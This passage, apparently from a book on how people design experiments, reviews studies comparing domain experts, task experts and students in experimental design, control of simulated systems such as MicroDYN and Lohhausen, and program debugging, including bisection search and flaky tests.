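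The undergraduates took five minutes on average and produced one design each. The task experts took 13 minutes and produced three each, and the domain experts took 14 minutes and produced about four. Many of the undergraduates thought of the "Pepsi challenge", a television commercial about which cola people prefer, although the manufacturer had asked what people taste.

The domain experts began by questioning the problem they were given. One suggested that the complaints might come from a change in raw materials, detergent left in the bottles, or poor marketing. Another wondered whether the drink had become too expensive or its drinkers were getting older. Questioning the problem in this way could save more work than any improvement in the design, because even a perfect taste test would miss most of these causes. On average, the domain experts made 10.5 remarks about the problem before developing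 a design, compared with 5.7 for the task experts and 2.2 for the undergraduates.

The task experts had no standard method for studying taste, so they borrowed methods from elsewhere. One had recently studied how people perceive highways, using a technique that arranges things on a map according to how similar people find them. He proposed mapping the colas this way, then realized that three drinks were too few and he should add other soft drinks.

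Task experts also ran through the procedure in their heads to find problems. One imagined a taster finishing the first drink and wondered what should happen before the next one. He thought of bread, a short wait or a neutral drink, but said he did not know enough to choose. Task experts interrupted their plans like this 3.3 times on average. Domain experts did so only 0.5 times, presumably because they already knew a workable procedure. Schunn and Anderson later wrote that both groups of experts did this kind of mental simulation, but Schraagen's counts do not support that.

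Schraagen also compared the order of people's remarks with an orderly plan of working out the question, choosing a general method, filling in the details, and checking them against principles such as varying the order of the drinks. Both groups of experts followed this plan reasonably well, but he could not distinguish the order of the undergraduates' steps from chance. The groups were tiny and only Schraagen coded the remarks, so this is better evidence that the undergraduates were disorganized than that the two groups of experts planned alike.

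*How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) reports that the task experts' designs were nevertheless much worse. According to Schunn and Anderson, other specialists in the field rated the designs, and the task experts' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. The raters may have favoured methods they used themselves. But a researcher who doesn't know how to stop one drink affecting the taste of the next could easily spend a whole experiment finding out.

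### A problem further from home

Schraagen's task experts were still working within psychology. In 1983, Voss, Tyler and Yengo had compared people whose fields were further apart. They asked specialists in Soviet politics, other political scientists, chemists, and students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production. Schunn and Anderson describe how each group responded.

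Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and proposed a few general solutions. The chemists, like the students, spent little time on the problem and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

The chemists' research training apparently did not help them here. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. A chemist who knows to look for the causes of a shortage can't do much if she knows nothing about collective farms. The problem was also a poor test of skill at experimenting, because participants had to improve a result rather than explain it, and they could not try anything out. Schunn and Anderson designed the spacing study to avoid both flaws.

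### Why does spaced study help?

Four domain experts, six task experts and 30 undergraduates used the simulated laboratory to test two explanations of why people remember more when they spread out their study.

The *shifting-context theory* holds that people link a memory to the surroundings and mood in which they form it. Widely spaced study sessions create more varied links, so at least one link is more likely to match the conditions of a later test. The *frequency-regularity theory* holds that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets something to how often it encounters it. If a word appears several times within a few minutes, the mind treats it as something it will need only briefly.

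Participants designed experiments in which imaginary volunteers studied lists of words and then took a memory test. Participants could vary three features of the study sessions: the number of repetitions, the time between them, and whether the room or mood changed between sessions. They could also vary three features of the test: how long after study it took place, whether the room or mood differed from the study sessions, and the type of test. In free recall, volunteers listed the words they remembered. In recognition, they picked out words they had seen. In stem completion, they completed words from their opening letters, which measures memory indirectly.

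A single experiment could vary up to four of these factors, with two or three settings each, and the program created every combination. Participants had to predict the percentage of correct answers in each condition, which made large experiments more work. The program then displayed the results beside the predictions, with averages for each row and column. Participants could look back at earlier results at any time.

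One domain expert first noted that context played no part in the frequency-regularity theory, so an effect of context would help to distinguish that theory from the shifting-context theory. In the simulation, changing rooms or moods between study sessions made no difference, which was strong evidence against the shifting-context theory.

The other theory was harder to judge. Volunteers forgot closely spaced material faster, as it predicts. But its strict form also predicts that people will do especially well when the delay before the test matches the time between study sessions, and they did not. It also could not explain why spacing made no difference to stem completion.

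Participants could discover these problems only if they designed the right experiments, and knowledge of memory research helped them do this in two ways. To check for the matching effect, they had to choose delays in the same range as the times between sessions. The domain experts always did this, but the other groups often did not. To see that spacing had no effect on stem completion, participants had to vary the kind of test. The domain experts did this more often than the task experts, because memory researchers know that direct and indirect tests often give different results.

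### Fewer experiments, but larger ones

The domain experts averaged 2.8 experiments, the task experts 4.8, and the students, whether stronger or weaker in mathematics, just under six. Since every group worked for about the same time, the domain experts spent about 13 minutes on each experiment, the task experts eight, and the students six or a little more.

The difference between 2.8 and 4.8 is weak evidence, because it passed Schunn and Anderson's lenient threshold of *p* < .2 but not the usual .05. If the two groups did not really differ, a result would pass this lenient threshold by chance one time in five. Schunn and Anderson chose it because they had so few professors that a stricter test would have missed real differences. They also expected the two groups to be equally good at general skills, and a lenient threshold makes that equality harder to claim. That is a good reason to use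 it for those skills, but it also makes it too easy to claim that the groups differ. Schunn and Anderson's later chapter on teaching reports the difference between the two averages without mentioning that it was marginal.

The task experts did not run significantly fewer experiments than the students, so the study is not good evidence that research training alone reduces the number of experiments people run.

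The domain experts' experiments were also larger, so they may not have used fewer conditions in total. Schunn and Anderson show the average number of conditions only in a chart, but their description of the designs allows a rough estimate. The task experts varied at most two factors, usually with two settings each. That makes about four conditions per experiment, or about 19 over their 4.8 experiments. To match that total, the domain experts would have needed about 6.9 conditions in each of their 2.8 experiments.

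| Possible design for a domain expert | Conditions per experiment | Total over 2.8 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, two settings each | 4 | 11 |
| Two factors, one with two settings and one with three | 6 | 17 |
| Three factors, two settings each | 8 | 22 |
| Two factors, three settings each | 9 | 25 |
| Three factors, two with two settings and one with three | 12 | 34 |

The domain experts varied two or more factors, and used three settings about as often as two. In their chapter on teaching, Schunn and Anderson also warn readers from other fields that the size of these designs may shock them, and say that designs with more than 20 conditions are not uncommon in this kind of research. They would hardly have needed that warning if the average had been below seven conditions, so the domain experts probably ran more conditions than the task experts. The stronger students probably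 did too, since their experiments were larger than the task experts' and at least as numerous. The task experts, who were professors but did not study memory, therefore probably ran the fewest conditions of any group.

The domain experts' approach is better for a laboratory that has plenty of volunteers but must wait months for each result. The experts needed fewer rounds because they did more in each one, as Anna did when she baked four loaves in one afternoon. A laboratory that is short of volunteers might not save anything, although in a factorial design each volunteer contributes to several comparisons.

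Large experiments also help only people who can understand the results. Schunn and Anderson (1998), in *Scientific Discovery*, report that the domain experts could interpret their large tables, but that such tables often overwhelmed the students. Half of the students tried to vary more than four factors at once, which none of the task experts did. The task experts seem to have known that they should start with simple experiments when a subject is unfamiliar.

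### The skills that professors shared

Schunn and Anderson wrote each skill as an if-then rule to predict whether it would depend on subject knowledge. "If not varying a variable, use the same value as in the last experiment" requires no facts about memory, so they classed it as general. "If testing a memory phenomenon, consider varying the kind of test" requires such facts, so they classed it as specific.

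| | Domain experts | Task experts | Students, higher maths | Students, lower maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking three general rules for choosing settings | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment with every score above 90% or below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Average accuracy about the effects of single factors | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
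| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |

The first row shows the most striking failure. Schunn and Anderson asked everyone to find out which theory was right, but many students just investigated what each factor did. Most of the students could judge the theories when asked, so the problem was not simply a failure to understand them. In the follow-up with psychology students, one typical response was "Oh, the theories. What were they again?" Those who ignored the theories worked for as long as everyone else, so they were not being lazy.

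The second row covers basic good practice, such as comparing settings that are far enough apart to make a difference. Someone who compares two repetitions with three may miss an effect that comparing two with five would have shown.

Students could read the effects of single factors about as well as the task experts, but they had much more trouble with interactions. Both groups of professors recognized interactions equally well, the stronger students recognized them less often, and the weaker students rarely did. Students also reported interactions that were only random variation. After subtracting these false reports from the correct ones, Schunn and Anderson found no sign that students could tell a real interaction from noise.

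With all scores combined, the two groups of professors were equally good at the ten general skills and far better than the students. On the three specific skills, the domain experts did much better than everyone else, and the task experts did no better than the students. General skill was not enough to ensure the right answer, since the domain experts were the only group in which everyone rejected the shifting-context theory.

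Two of the ten general rules complicate these totals. The domain experts broke the rule "Keep experiments simple". Schunn and Anderson argue that experimenters need to keep things simple only when they could not otherwise interpret the results. Judging when that is requires knowledge of the subject, so the rule is only partly general. The other rule, keeping background settings the same from one experiment to the next, was not specific to scientists, because the stronger students followed it about as well as the professors. An early report of the study, *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, concluded that some general skills are not specific to scientists.

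The third row of the table covers experiments that were too easy or too hard. If volunteers remember almost everything in every condition, the experimenter can't tell which condition helped. No domain expert made this mistake, and one of the six task experts (17%) did, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Seven participants ran such an experiment, and *Scientific Discovery* reports that six of them responded with a suitable change, usually to the delay before the test. The seventh kept testing people after a one-minute delay and got near-perfect scores in six of nine experiments. Most of these participants therefore lost about one experiment by not knowing how hard the test would be. That was a few minutes' work in the simulation, but the same mistake would have taken at least three weeks in a real study with a delay of 20 days before the test.

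### Swapping fields

The biggest weakness of both Schraagen's study and the spacing study is that the task experts worked close to their own fields. Schunn and Anderson reply that social and memory psychologists differ in their questions, their theories and many of their methods. But all ten professors in their study worked in the same department, and knowing how to read a table of average scores from groups of volunteers is useful throughout psychology.

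Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, studied two fields that are further apart. They recruited 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology, and 33 undergraduates. Each participant worked on two simulated problems with the same structure. One was to find out how six factors, such as water temperature and acidity, affected the growth of a bacterium that causes sores on fish. The other was to find out how managers' skills affected how objectively they appraised employees. Every graduate student therefore had one problem from a familiar field and one from an unfamiliar field, which makes this a better comparison than one between different groups of professors.

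The graduate students did about equally well in both fields. They tried a wider range of settings than the undergraduates and drew more accurate conclusions. They changed an average of 1.23 factors between experiments, compared with 1.42 for the undergraduates, so more of their comparisons isolated a single cause. They also took longer notes and more often used them to keep track of their hypotheses, while the undergraduates wrote few notes or none.

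The graduate students got more accurate answers than the undergraduates from a similar number of experiments. They averaged 48 in their own field and 45 in the other, compared with 37 for the undergraduates, and none of these differences was significant. Each experiment was only one condition, and participants could run as many as they liked. Running a few extra to cover more of the range was sensible because it took only a little time.

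The result is good evidence that some general skills carry over between quite different sciences, but much weaker evidence that subject knowledge doesn't matter. Harrison and Schunn had already chosen the six factors and what to measure, so biologists couldn't use their knowledge to make those choices. The researchers had also altered the effects of two factors in each problem to produce surprising results, and reversed the usual direction of one, so prior knowledge could even be misleading. The domain experts in the cola study used their knowledge mainly to question the problem and choose workable procedures, and Harrison and Schunn's task required neither.

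An investigator designing a clinical trial has to choose patients and doses before she has any results, and a poor choice can harm someone. The case study of trial design by Hmelo-Silver, Nagarajan and Day compared only experts and novices, so it can't separate knowledge of medicine from skill at designing trials.

### Learned or selected for

Professors may have good general skills because they learned them, or because people who lacked them never became professors. In the spacing study, students with higher and lower mathematics scores hardly differed overall, but nine of the 14 with higher scores mentioned the theories, compared with one of the 16 others. This weakens the evidence that general ability did not explain the professors' lead. The higher-scoring group included six students of engineering, mathematics or computer science, while the other group included only one, so their education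 may explain part of the difference.

Harrison and Schunn had a similar problem, because their graduate students had higher admissions test scores than the undergraduates. But these scores did not predict performance on any of the main measures, which makes ability a less likely explanation.

In their chapter on teaching, Schunn and Anderson compared psychology students before and after a course in research methods on six general skills. The students who had taken a course did better on three of them, by roughly half a standard deviation each. They more often used the theories to design experiments and interpret results, and were less likely to begin with an overcomplicated experiment. The professors were still significantly better at all six skills.

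The courses had no effect on whether students recognized interactions, although this was the skill the instructors said they taught most. Nobody taught students to keep background settings the same between experiments, and they did not improve at that either. Instructors may not have thought to mention a habit they followed without noticing. These results suggest that students can learn some of the professors' general skills, but only to a limited extent in a single course. Professors may have learned the rest through years of practice, or many people who never master these skills may leave research. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing the same students repeatedly, from their first methods course until they become established scientists or leave.

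## Learning to control a system of connected variables

A bakery business, unlike a flat loaf, keeps changing while the baker decides what to test next. If she cuts her prices, more customers come, and weeks later her overworked assistants may resign. The price of flour may also rise, whatever she does. To learn from the price cut, she has to separate its effects from changes that would have happened anyway, while keeping the shop open.

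Psychologists study this kind of learning with microworlds, simulated systems like the MilkTruck puzzle. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) lists the typical features of complex systems: they have many variables, the variables affect one another, the situation develops over time, much of it is hidden, and the participant's goals conflict.

### A system with two controls

MicroDYN is a widely used test of small systems, most with three inputs that participants set and three outputs that they watch. Participants spend about five minutes on each system (Schoppek and Fischer, 2015, *Complex problem solving*). They explore it, draw a diagram of the links they find, and then try to bring the outputs to target values. In an example from *Taking a Closer Look*, a handball coach has to find out how three kinds of training affect her players' motivation, exhaustion and power of throw.

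Suppose a coach has only two inputs, weekly hours of match practice (*A*) and of massage (*B*), and two outputs, motivation (*M*) and exhaustion (*E*). These equations, which she can't see, give next week's values:

next *M* = *M* + 2*A*

next *E* = *E* + *A* − 2*B* + 2

Match practice raises both motivation and exhaustion, and massage lowers exhaustion. The 2 at the end is a drift term, the two points of exhaustion that the season adds each week whatever the coach does. Both outputs start at 20.

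| Week | Match practice | Massage | Motivation | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 hours | 0 hours | 20 → 20 | 20 → 22 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 0 hours | 20 → 22 | 22 → 25 |
| 3 | 0 hours | 1 hour | 22 → 22 | 25 → 25 |

In week 1 the coach does nothing and discovers that exhaustion drifts up by two points on its own. In week 2 she uses match practice and exhaustion rises by three points, so she can attribute only one of them to the practice. In week 3 she uses massage instead and exhaustion doesn't change, so massage must have removed two points, cancelling the drift.

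If she had skipped the first week, she would have concluded that massage is useless and that match practice is three times as tiring as it really is. She would have made these mistakes even if she varied one thing at a time, because exhaustion depends on three unknowns (the effect of practice, the effect of massage and the drift), and two trials can't determine all three. A week with an hour of each could have replaced the first week, but only if the two effects add together.

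She can now try to raise motivation to 30 while keeping exhaustion at 25. Four hours of match practice will add eight points of motivation and four of exhaustion. The drift will add another two points of exhaustion, so she needs three hours of massage to remove those six points. If the prediction fails, the effects are not proportional or not additive. If it succeeds, she still has to provide an hour of massage every week to keep exhaustion at 25.

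Delays would make this harder. If massage took three weeks to work, exhaustion would rise by two points in week 3 and stop rising in a later week, when the coach might be trying something else. She would have to wait after each change before making another.

*PULSE* means setting all the inputs to zero and watching the system. In *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, people who had practised on MicroDYN did better on a larger dynamic task, and their use of PULSE could explain the benefit. The evidence was unclear on whether varying one thing at a time explained it. Practice on the larger task did not detectably help with MicroDYN, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit.

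### A town and a shirt factory

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues built a much larger microworld, a small town called Lohhausen with more than 2,000 variables. Students governed it as mayor for ten simulated years, which took about ten hours. They had no list of possible decisions and heard about many problems at once, some important and some not, such as youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles.

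*Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"; Dörner, 1983) compared the most and least successful mayors. The successful ones worked out what they wanted and kept to it from session to session. The others dealt with whatever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it when a worse one appeared. They jumped between topics, which Dörner calls *thematic vagabonding*, or became absorbed in details.

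The successful and unsuccessful mayors asked similar questions at first, but the successful ones later asked fewer and more detailed questions. They also made more decisions and supported each main measure with others. For example, a mayor might arrange finance for new housing as well as build it. If judged by their number of interventions, the successful mayors would look less efficient than the unsuccessful ones.

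Dörner attributes the mayors' results to how they thought, but the results could also have affected their thinking. A mayor whose town is collapsing has more emergencies and so more reasons to change topic. Comparing only the best and worst mayors also makes the differences look larger than they would be among typical participants.

In the Tailorshop, another German microworld, participants run a shirt factory for 12 simulated months. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* describes its 24 variables. Each month, participants set values such as shirt prices, wages and the number of employees, which affect sales, production and motivation. They have to improve the factory's assets and profitability, and perhaps also its reputation.

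### What goes wrong, and whether managers do better

Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, catalogue 24 errors that they observed in three other microworlds, including several errors of experimentation. One team running a simulated chocolate company correctly traced poor sales to weak demand and fixed the problem. That one success persuaded the team that it no longer needed to test its explanation. When sales of one product fell later, the team assumed the same cause and repeated the same measures, which failed because the company now had too few sales representatives.

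Other participants ignored the future. A team advising a herding people in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, decided that there was enough pasture for the current herd but did not consider that it might grow. Some groups made the opposite mistake and collected too much information. They had three hours to manage 24 simulated months and spent the first 90 minutes on analysis before making any decision, so for half the available time they had no results of their own to learn from.

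Dörner and Güss think people often make these errors to protect their sense of competence. For example, people who admit that an old explanation no longer works must also admit that they do not understand the situation. This is plausible, but Dörner and Güss mostly inferred such motives from watching people and did not test them.

The participants included 75 managers and several hundred students. Only the managers ran the chocolate company, so business experience did not prevent the error about sales. But we can't tell whether students would have made it more often. Dörner and Güss did not compare the groups, and the managers worked in teams during training programmes, while the students worked alone.

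### Does intelligence predict success?

Dörner reported in 1983 that neither intelligence nor education explained who governed Lohhausen well, and that scientists did no better or worse than people from the humanities. Those who governed well tended to stay calm and switch easily between detailed analysis and a broader view.

Later evidence contradicts the claim about intelligence. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance. Differences in intelligence therefore account for just under a fifth of the variation in performance.

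The results differ partly because researchers measured the skill in different ways. According to *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, the link was strongest with the newest method, but did not depend significantly on which kind of intelligence test researchers used. The newest method gives people several small systems instead of one large one, which can make their scores more *reliable*. A reliability of 1 means that a score contains no random error, and a reliability of 0 means that it contains nothing else. Random error weakens correlations according to this formula:

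observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and performance in controlling a system is 0.6, and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. If one run of a simulated town has a reliability of only 0.4, because an early accident can affect everything afterwards, researchers should expect an observed correlation of 0.36. If a set of small systems has a reliability of 0.9, they should expect 0.54. Early studies of students would also have tended to find weak correlations, because students differ less in intelligence than the general population does.

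The tests also changed in content, and a small system with a few hidden links is more like an intelligence-test puzzle than a simulated town is. The stronger correlation may therefore partly reflect a narrower task. The two kinds of test still don't measure exactly the same thing, since Dörner and Funke mention evidence that adding MicroDYN scores to reasoning-test scores slightly improves predictions of school grades.

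### How much the exploration strategy explains

Computers can log every setting that participants try. In 2012, PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, included interactive problems of this kind in more than 40 countries. Students who varied one thing at a time in a climate-control task did much better overall. Among 1,476 Finnish ninth graders working on MicroDYN, those who occasionally just watched the system also did better.

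Exploration also helps explain differences between groups. *Using process data to explain group differences* (Eichmann, 2020) reports that differences in how boys and girls interacted with the PISA problems fully accounted for the gap in their scores across the countries studied. Differences in interaction did not account for the gap between students with and without a migration background. The analysis can't establish that teaching girls and boys the same strategy would close the gender gap, because confidence or interest might affect both how students explore and how well they score.

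We also can't judge from log files how important a strategy is outside the test. Test designers choose systems that students can understand completely within a few minutes, and varying one thing at a time is an excellent way to understand them. A strong link between that strategy and the score is therefore partly a result of the test's design.

Exploring a system well does not guarantee controlling it well either. In *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, the links from using PULSE to knowing the system, and from knowing it to controlling it, were weaker than expected until the researchers combined scores from several tasks. In 1984, Berry and Broadbent found that some people controlled production well in a simulated sugar factory without being able to explain how the factory worked.

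### Exploring or aiming at a target

The psychologists Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak studied how participants' goals affect what they learn. Participants with a *specific goal* had to bring the system's outputs to set values, while those with a *nonspecific goal* only had to explore the system. Those told to explore generally learned more about how the system worked.

The handball team illustrates why. A coach with a target for motivation and exhaustion might change both inputs every week and keep whatever brings the team closer to it. She could reach the target without knowing what massage does, and would have to start again if the target changed. A coach who is free to explore can spend a week doing nothing or trying only massage, even if this takes the team further from the target. Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak explained the effect using the two search spaces described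 in the BigTrak studies. A target encourages people to search for settings that work, while exploration encourages them to search for rules as well.

*Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008) reports the same advantage for people who only watched during the learning stage. The goal therefore affects more than the choice of experiments. Someone watching another person's trials can look either for rules or only for a way to reach the target.

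But nonspecific goals are not always better. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman ran three experiments with a balance scale and found that nonspecific goals led some people to discover the rule. Among those who did not discover it, people with specific goals were faster and more accurate on difficult problems. *Goal Specificity and Learning* reviews evidence that specific goals can help people learn. A specific goal can be useful if learners have to understand the relationship they are supposed to discover in order to reach it.

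Open exploration is therefore a good choice when an investigator will need her knowledge for several later goals and can tolerate some bad results while she learns. A mayor or factory manager often can't tolerate them, because the results of her experiments affect other people.

### Do small systems measure the same skill?

Joachim Funke, who helped to develop the small systems, came to doubt that they measure what large ones measure. In *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms of causal cognition* (2014), he argued that a MicroDYN problem requires only finding causal links by experiment and using them to reach a goal. Greiff and Martin replied in *What you see is what you (don't) get* (2014) by distinguishing the tests from the ability that researchers use them to measure, since two tests can look very different and still draw on the same ability.

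Samuel Greiff and four colleagues then compared the tests directly. In *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough* (2015), they concluded that small-system tests are more valid measures of complex problem solving than the Tailorshop. Researchers who had worked on both kinds of test rejected this conclusion in *When Less Is Less*. They criticized the statistics and pointed out that the evidence for the small tests consisted mostly of correlations with school grades.

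Dörner and Funke go further and propose that a problem is simple, not complex, if varying one thing at a time solves it. They find it hard to imagine a manager running a business that way. Their definition is too strict, because a manager may well try a new price in one shop and leave the other shops unchanged. But she must first decide that price is worth investigating, whereas MicroDYN participants don't have to make that decision because they are given a short list of inputs.

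The small tests better measure how well someone identifies links among a few known variables, because they give several scores in an hour and depend little on prior knowledge. They are much weaker evidence of who could run Lohhausen well. School grades can't show who could, because most school problems also come with the relevant variables already chosen.

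## Finding the fault in a program

*Debugging*, which means finding and correcting a fault in a program, is experimentation under unusually easy conditions. The programmer knows what the program should do and that something is wrong with it. Running it again usually takes little effort, and she can often test an idea within minutes, whereas a mayor or factory manager may never learn which of her decisions worked.

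### From failure to repair

Suppose the baker uses a program to add up her customers' orders, and one evening the total is too high. Its programmer first has to *reproduce the failure*, which means finding a set of orders that gives a wrong total every time. Otherwise she can't tell whether a repair has worked. She discovers that the failure happens whenever a customer orders twice in one day.

Next she needs a hypothesis about where the fault is. The program reads the orders, groups them by customer, looks up the prices and adds everything up. She makes it print the grouped orders. If they are wrong, the fault is in the reading or the grouping; otherwise it comes later. She keeps dividing the remaining code this way until she reaches a line that seems to enter each customer's second order twice.

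Before repairing the line she suspects, the programmer should confirm that it is the cause. If it is, the total should be too high by exactly the price of the second order. After the repair, she should run the same orders again, along with some that gave correct totals before, because a repair can break something else.

Experienced programmers work in much the same way, according to *Heuristics for Automatic Localization of Software Faults*. They consistently identify which statements took part in the failure, pick out suspicious ones, and form hypotheses about the faulty variables and locations. Then they check these hypotheses by returning the program to its state at a chosen statement.

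### One bad change among 1,024

Programmers usually keep every earlier version of a program. Suppose an ordering program worked in spring, and one of the 1,024 changes made since then broke it. A programmer tests the version from just after change 512. If it fails, the bad change is among the first 512; otherwise, it is among the last 512. She then tests the version in the middle of the half that contains the bad change.

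Each test gives one bit of information, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, she finds the change in exactly 10 tests. Working forward from spring one version at a time would take about 512 tests on average. Git, a widely used system for storing versions, automates the halving with its "bisect" command.

The method works because the versions are in order and every version after the bad change contains it. Unlike the halving of light switches, it also works for a simple interaction. If two changes cause the failure only in combination, the program starts to fail when the later one is added, and the search finds that one.

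A novice with a reliable test can find the bad change in 10 runs, just as an expert can, because the search doesn't require understanding the program. An expert's knowledge is more useful for building the test and for working out why the change caused the failure.

### When the test sometimes passes wrongly

Some faults appear only occasionally, for example when two parts of a program finish in the wrong order. Suppose a version with the fault passes the test by luck 10% of the time, while a version without it always passes. After a lucky pass, the programmer searches the later half of the versions, even though the bad change is in the earlier half.

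At each step there is an even chance that the version she tests contains the fault. The chance of a wrong turn is therefore 5% per step, and the chance of getting through all 10 steps correctly is

(1 − 0.1/2)¹⁰ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a faulty version passes the test one time in ten, she will therefore blame the wrong change 40% of the time. She can fix this by repeating only the tests that pass, because in this example a failure is always genuine.

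| Passes required before she trusts a version | Chance of finding the right change | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 |
| 2 | 95% | about 15 |
| 3 | 99.5% | about 21 |

Doubling the number of runs almost eliminates the error if the lucky passes are independent of one another. They are not always independent. For example, a program that fails only at midnight will pass three tests run at noon.

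She can also run each test once and check the answer at the end. If a faulty version passes by luck, every version left to test contains the fault, so the search usually ends by blaming the change immediately after that version. If she runs that version several more times, it will probably fail at least once. She can also remove the blamed change from the latest version and see whether the failure goes away.

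### Do experts need fewer tests?

The best-known comparisons of expert and novice programmers mostly measured time and mistakes, not the number of tests. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, gave 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane a program that printed sales reports. The program was supposed to print a customer's number only on the first line for that customer, so it used a flag, a stored value that it set to "yes" when the customer changed and back to "no" after printing the number. For half of the programmers, Vessey removed the line that set the flag back to "no", so the number appeared on every line after the first change of customer. The other half received a version with the same error in the code for branches of the company.

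The programmers thought aloud while they studied the code, some input data, and the correct and incorrect reports. They worked from these listings instead of running tests, so the study can't show whether experts run fewer tests than novices.

Vessey classified the programmers as experts or novices afterwards, from the same transcripts. The eight experts were those who worked most smoothly, changing activity, returning to the original problem and jumping around the program less often. They averaged 15 minutes 40 seconds, compared with 28 minutes 3 seconds for the novices. All five programmers who proposed a wrong repair were novices.

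This comparison is partly circular, because anyone who gets stuck will reread the problem and jump around the code. The programmers' managers had also sorted them beforehand, mainly by experience, and the average times of those two groups were much closer, at 20 minutes 24 seconds and 23 minutes 19 seconds. The fastest programmer had been in the job for two weeks. Another attempt to identify experts in advance used how well programmers could recall a program, but this also explained little of the variation in debugging time.

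The transcripts are better evidence of how people go wrong. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', and only one programmer explicitly proposed that the flag was at fault before finding the error. Nine of the 19 hypotheses blamed the program for not clearing each line before printing the next. The printed report already ruled this out, because its first part was correct. Vessey notes that the programmers tended to look for a missing statement without asking what the report would look like if that statement were missing.

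Four novices held so firmly to an early hypothesis that they failed either to understand the program or to evaluate their repair. Two of them kept proposing changes and relied on the researcher to say whether each one worked. The novices proposed eight wrong repairs, and at a computer they would probably have had to run the program to test each one. Another novice found the error in under 14 minutes but spent 25 more convincing himself that he was right, because he had not yet worked out how the program fitted together.

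In a 1986 study by Leo Gugerty and Gary Olson, experts and novices looked for faults in LOGO and Pascal programs, which they could run. Experts were faster and more accurate, largely because they formed good hypotheses after studying less of the code. Novices often added new faults while looking for the original one, which experts did less often. Gugerty and Olson attributed the experts' success, at least on these simple programs, mainly to better understanding. The experts' speed doesn't necessarily mean that they ran fewer tests.

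Katz and Anderson (1987), in *Debugging*, studied students who knew LISP reasonably well and did not compare experts with novices. Most of the students' errors were slips that they were unlikely to repeat. The students had difficulty finding faults but could usually correct them once they had found them. They searched their own programs differently from other people's. Their search strategy affected which lines they looked at, but had little effect on whether they could recognize and correct a faulty line. A better strategy should therefore save programmers time by helping them reach the faulty line sooner.

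### Professionals and beginners at work

Even professional developers often look in the wrong place. Ko and Myers point out that most debugging tools depend on the developer choosing the right code to inspect, which rarely happens. They built the Whyline, a tool that lets a developer select a question about the program's output and then helps her work backwards to the cause. When participants investigated two real bug reports from an open-source project, those with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often as those with an ordinary debugger, which pauses a program at lines the developer chooses. Everyone had the same faults to find, so much of the difference probably came from where they looked.

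Professional programmers also need to know what the program is for. A programmer who knows nothing about sales reports might not recognize a repeated customer number as a fault. In *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999) observed maintenance engineers correcting faults in large programs. The engineers divided their attention about equally among the code, the methods it used and the real-world task it served, and often switched between them.

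Beginners often work less methodically. In *Novice Reflections on Debugging*, Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly (2021) asked students about their debugging habits and found that few systematically formed and tested hypotheses. Some were content with improvised methods, while others wanted to be more thorough. For *A Think-Aloud Study of Novice Debugging* (2023), the same researchers listened to first-year students think aloud while debugging. They report that understanding the code and gathering evidence helped students succeed, while imprecision and giving up early held them back.

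### Teaching people to debug

Children who had learned the programming language LOGO did not develop exceptional problem-solving skills that they could use elsewhere, according to Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO’s Effect on Thinking Skills*. The psychologist Roy Pea found this in studies at the Bank Street College of Education in New York. Many teachers in the 1980s had hoped that learning to program would make children better at solving problems in general. Pea recommended teaching children explicitly how to apply what they had learned.

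David Klahr and Sharon Carver began by setting out the steps and knowledge that debugging requires. In two pilot studies, students in ordinary LOGO courses did not discover effective debugging for themselves. Klahr and Carver then taught the steps directly, and children became better both at debugging LOGO programs and at tasks away from the computer, such as correcting faulty written directions. De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten (1992), in *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens* ("Cognitive Effects of Computer-Supported Learning"), contrast the disappointing early studies of LOGO with more positive later ones.

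But the new tasks were still debugging tasks. A child correcting directions knows where they should lead and that at least one is wrong. Her success at this is not evidence that she would design better experiments on something nobody yet understands.

### Where science is harder

Suppose two strains of yeast differ at 1,024 places in their DNA, and only one makes bread rise. A biologist could treat this as a debugging problem. The good strain provides the specification, and she knows the cause lies somewhere among the differences. She could build a strain with the first 512 differences, test whether it makes bread rise, and keep halving the set of differences that could contain the cause.

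A scientist comparing strains might fail where a programmer would succeed, because each difference between the strains could have only a small effect, in which case no single change would separate the strains that work from those that don't. Often she doesn't have a working strain to compare with. She may also be looking for the cause of an effect that is due to chance, or searching a list that doesn't contain the cause. A programmer who has one working version and one broken version can rule out both of these last two problems before starting.

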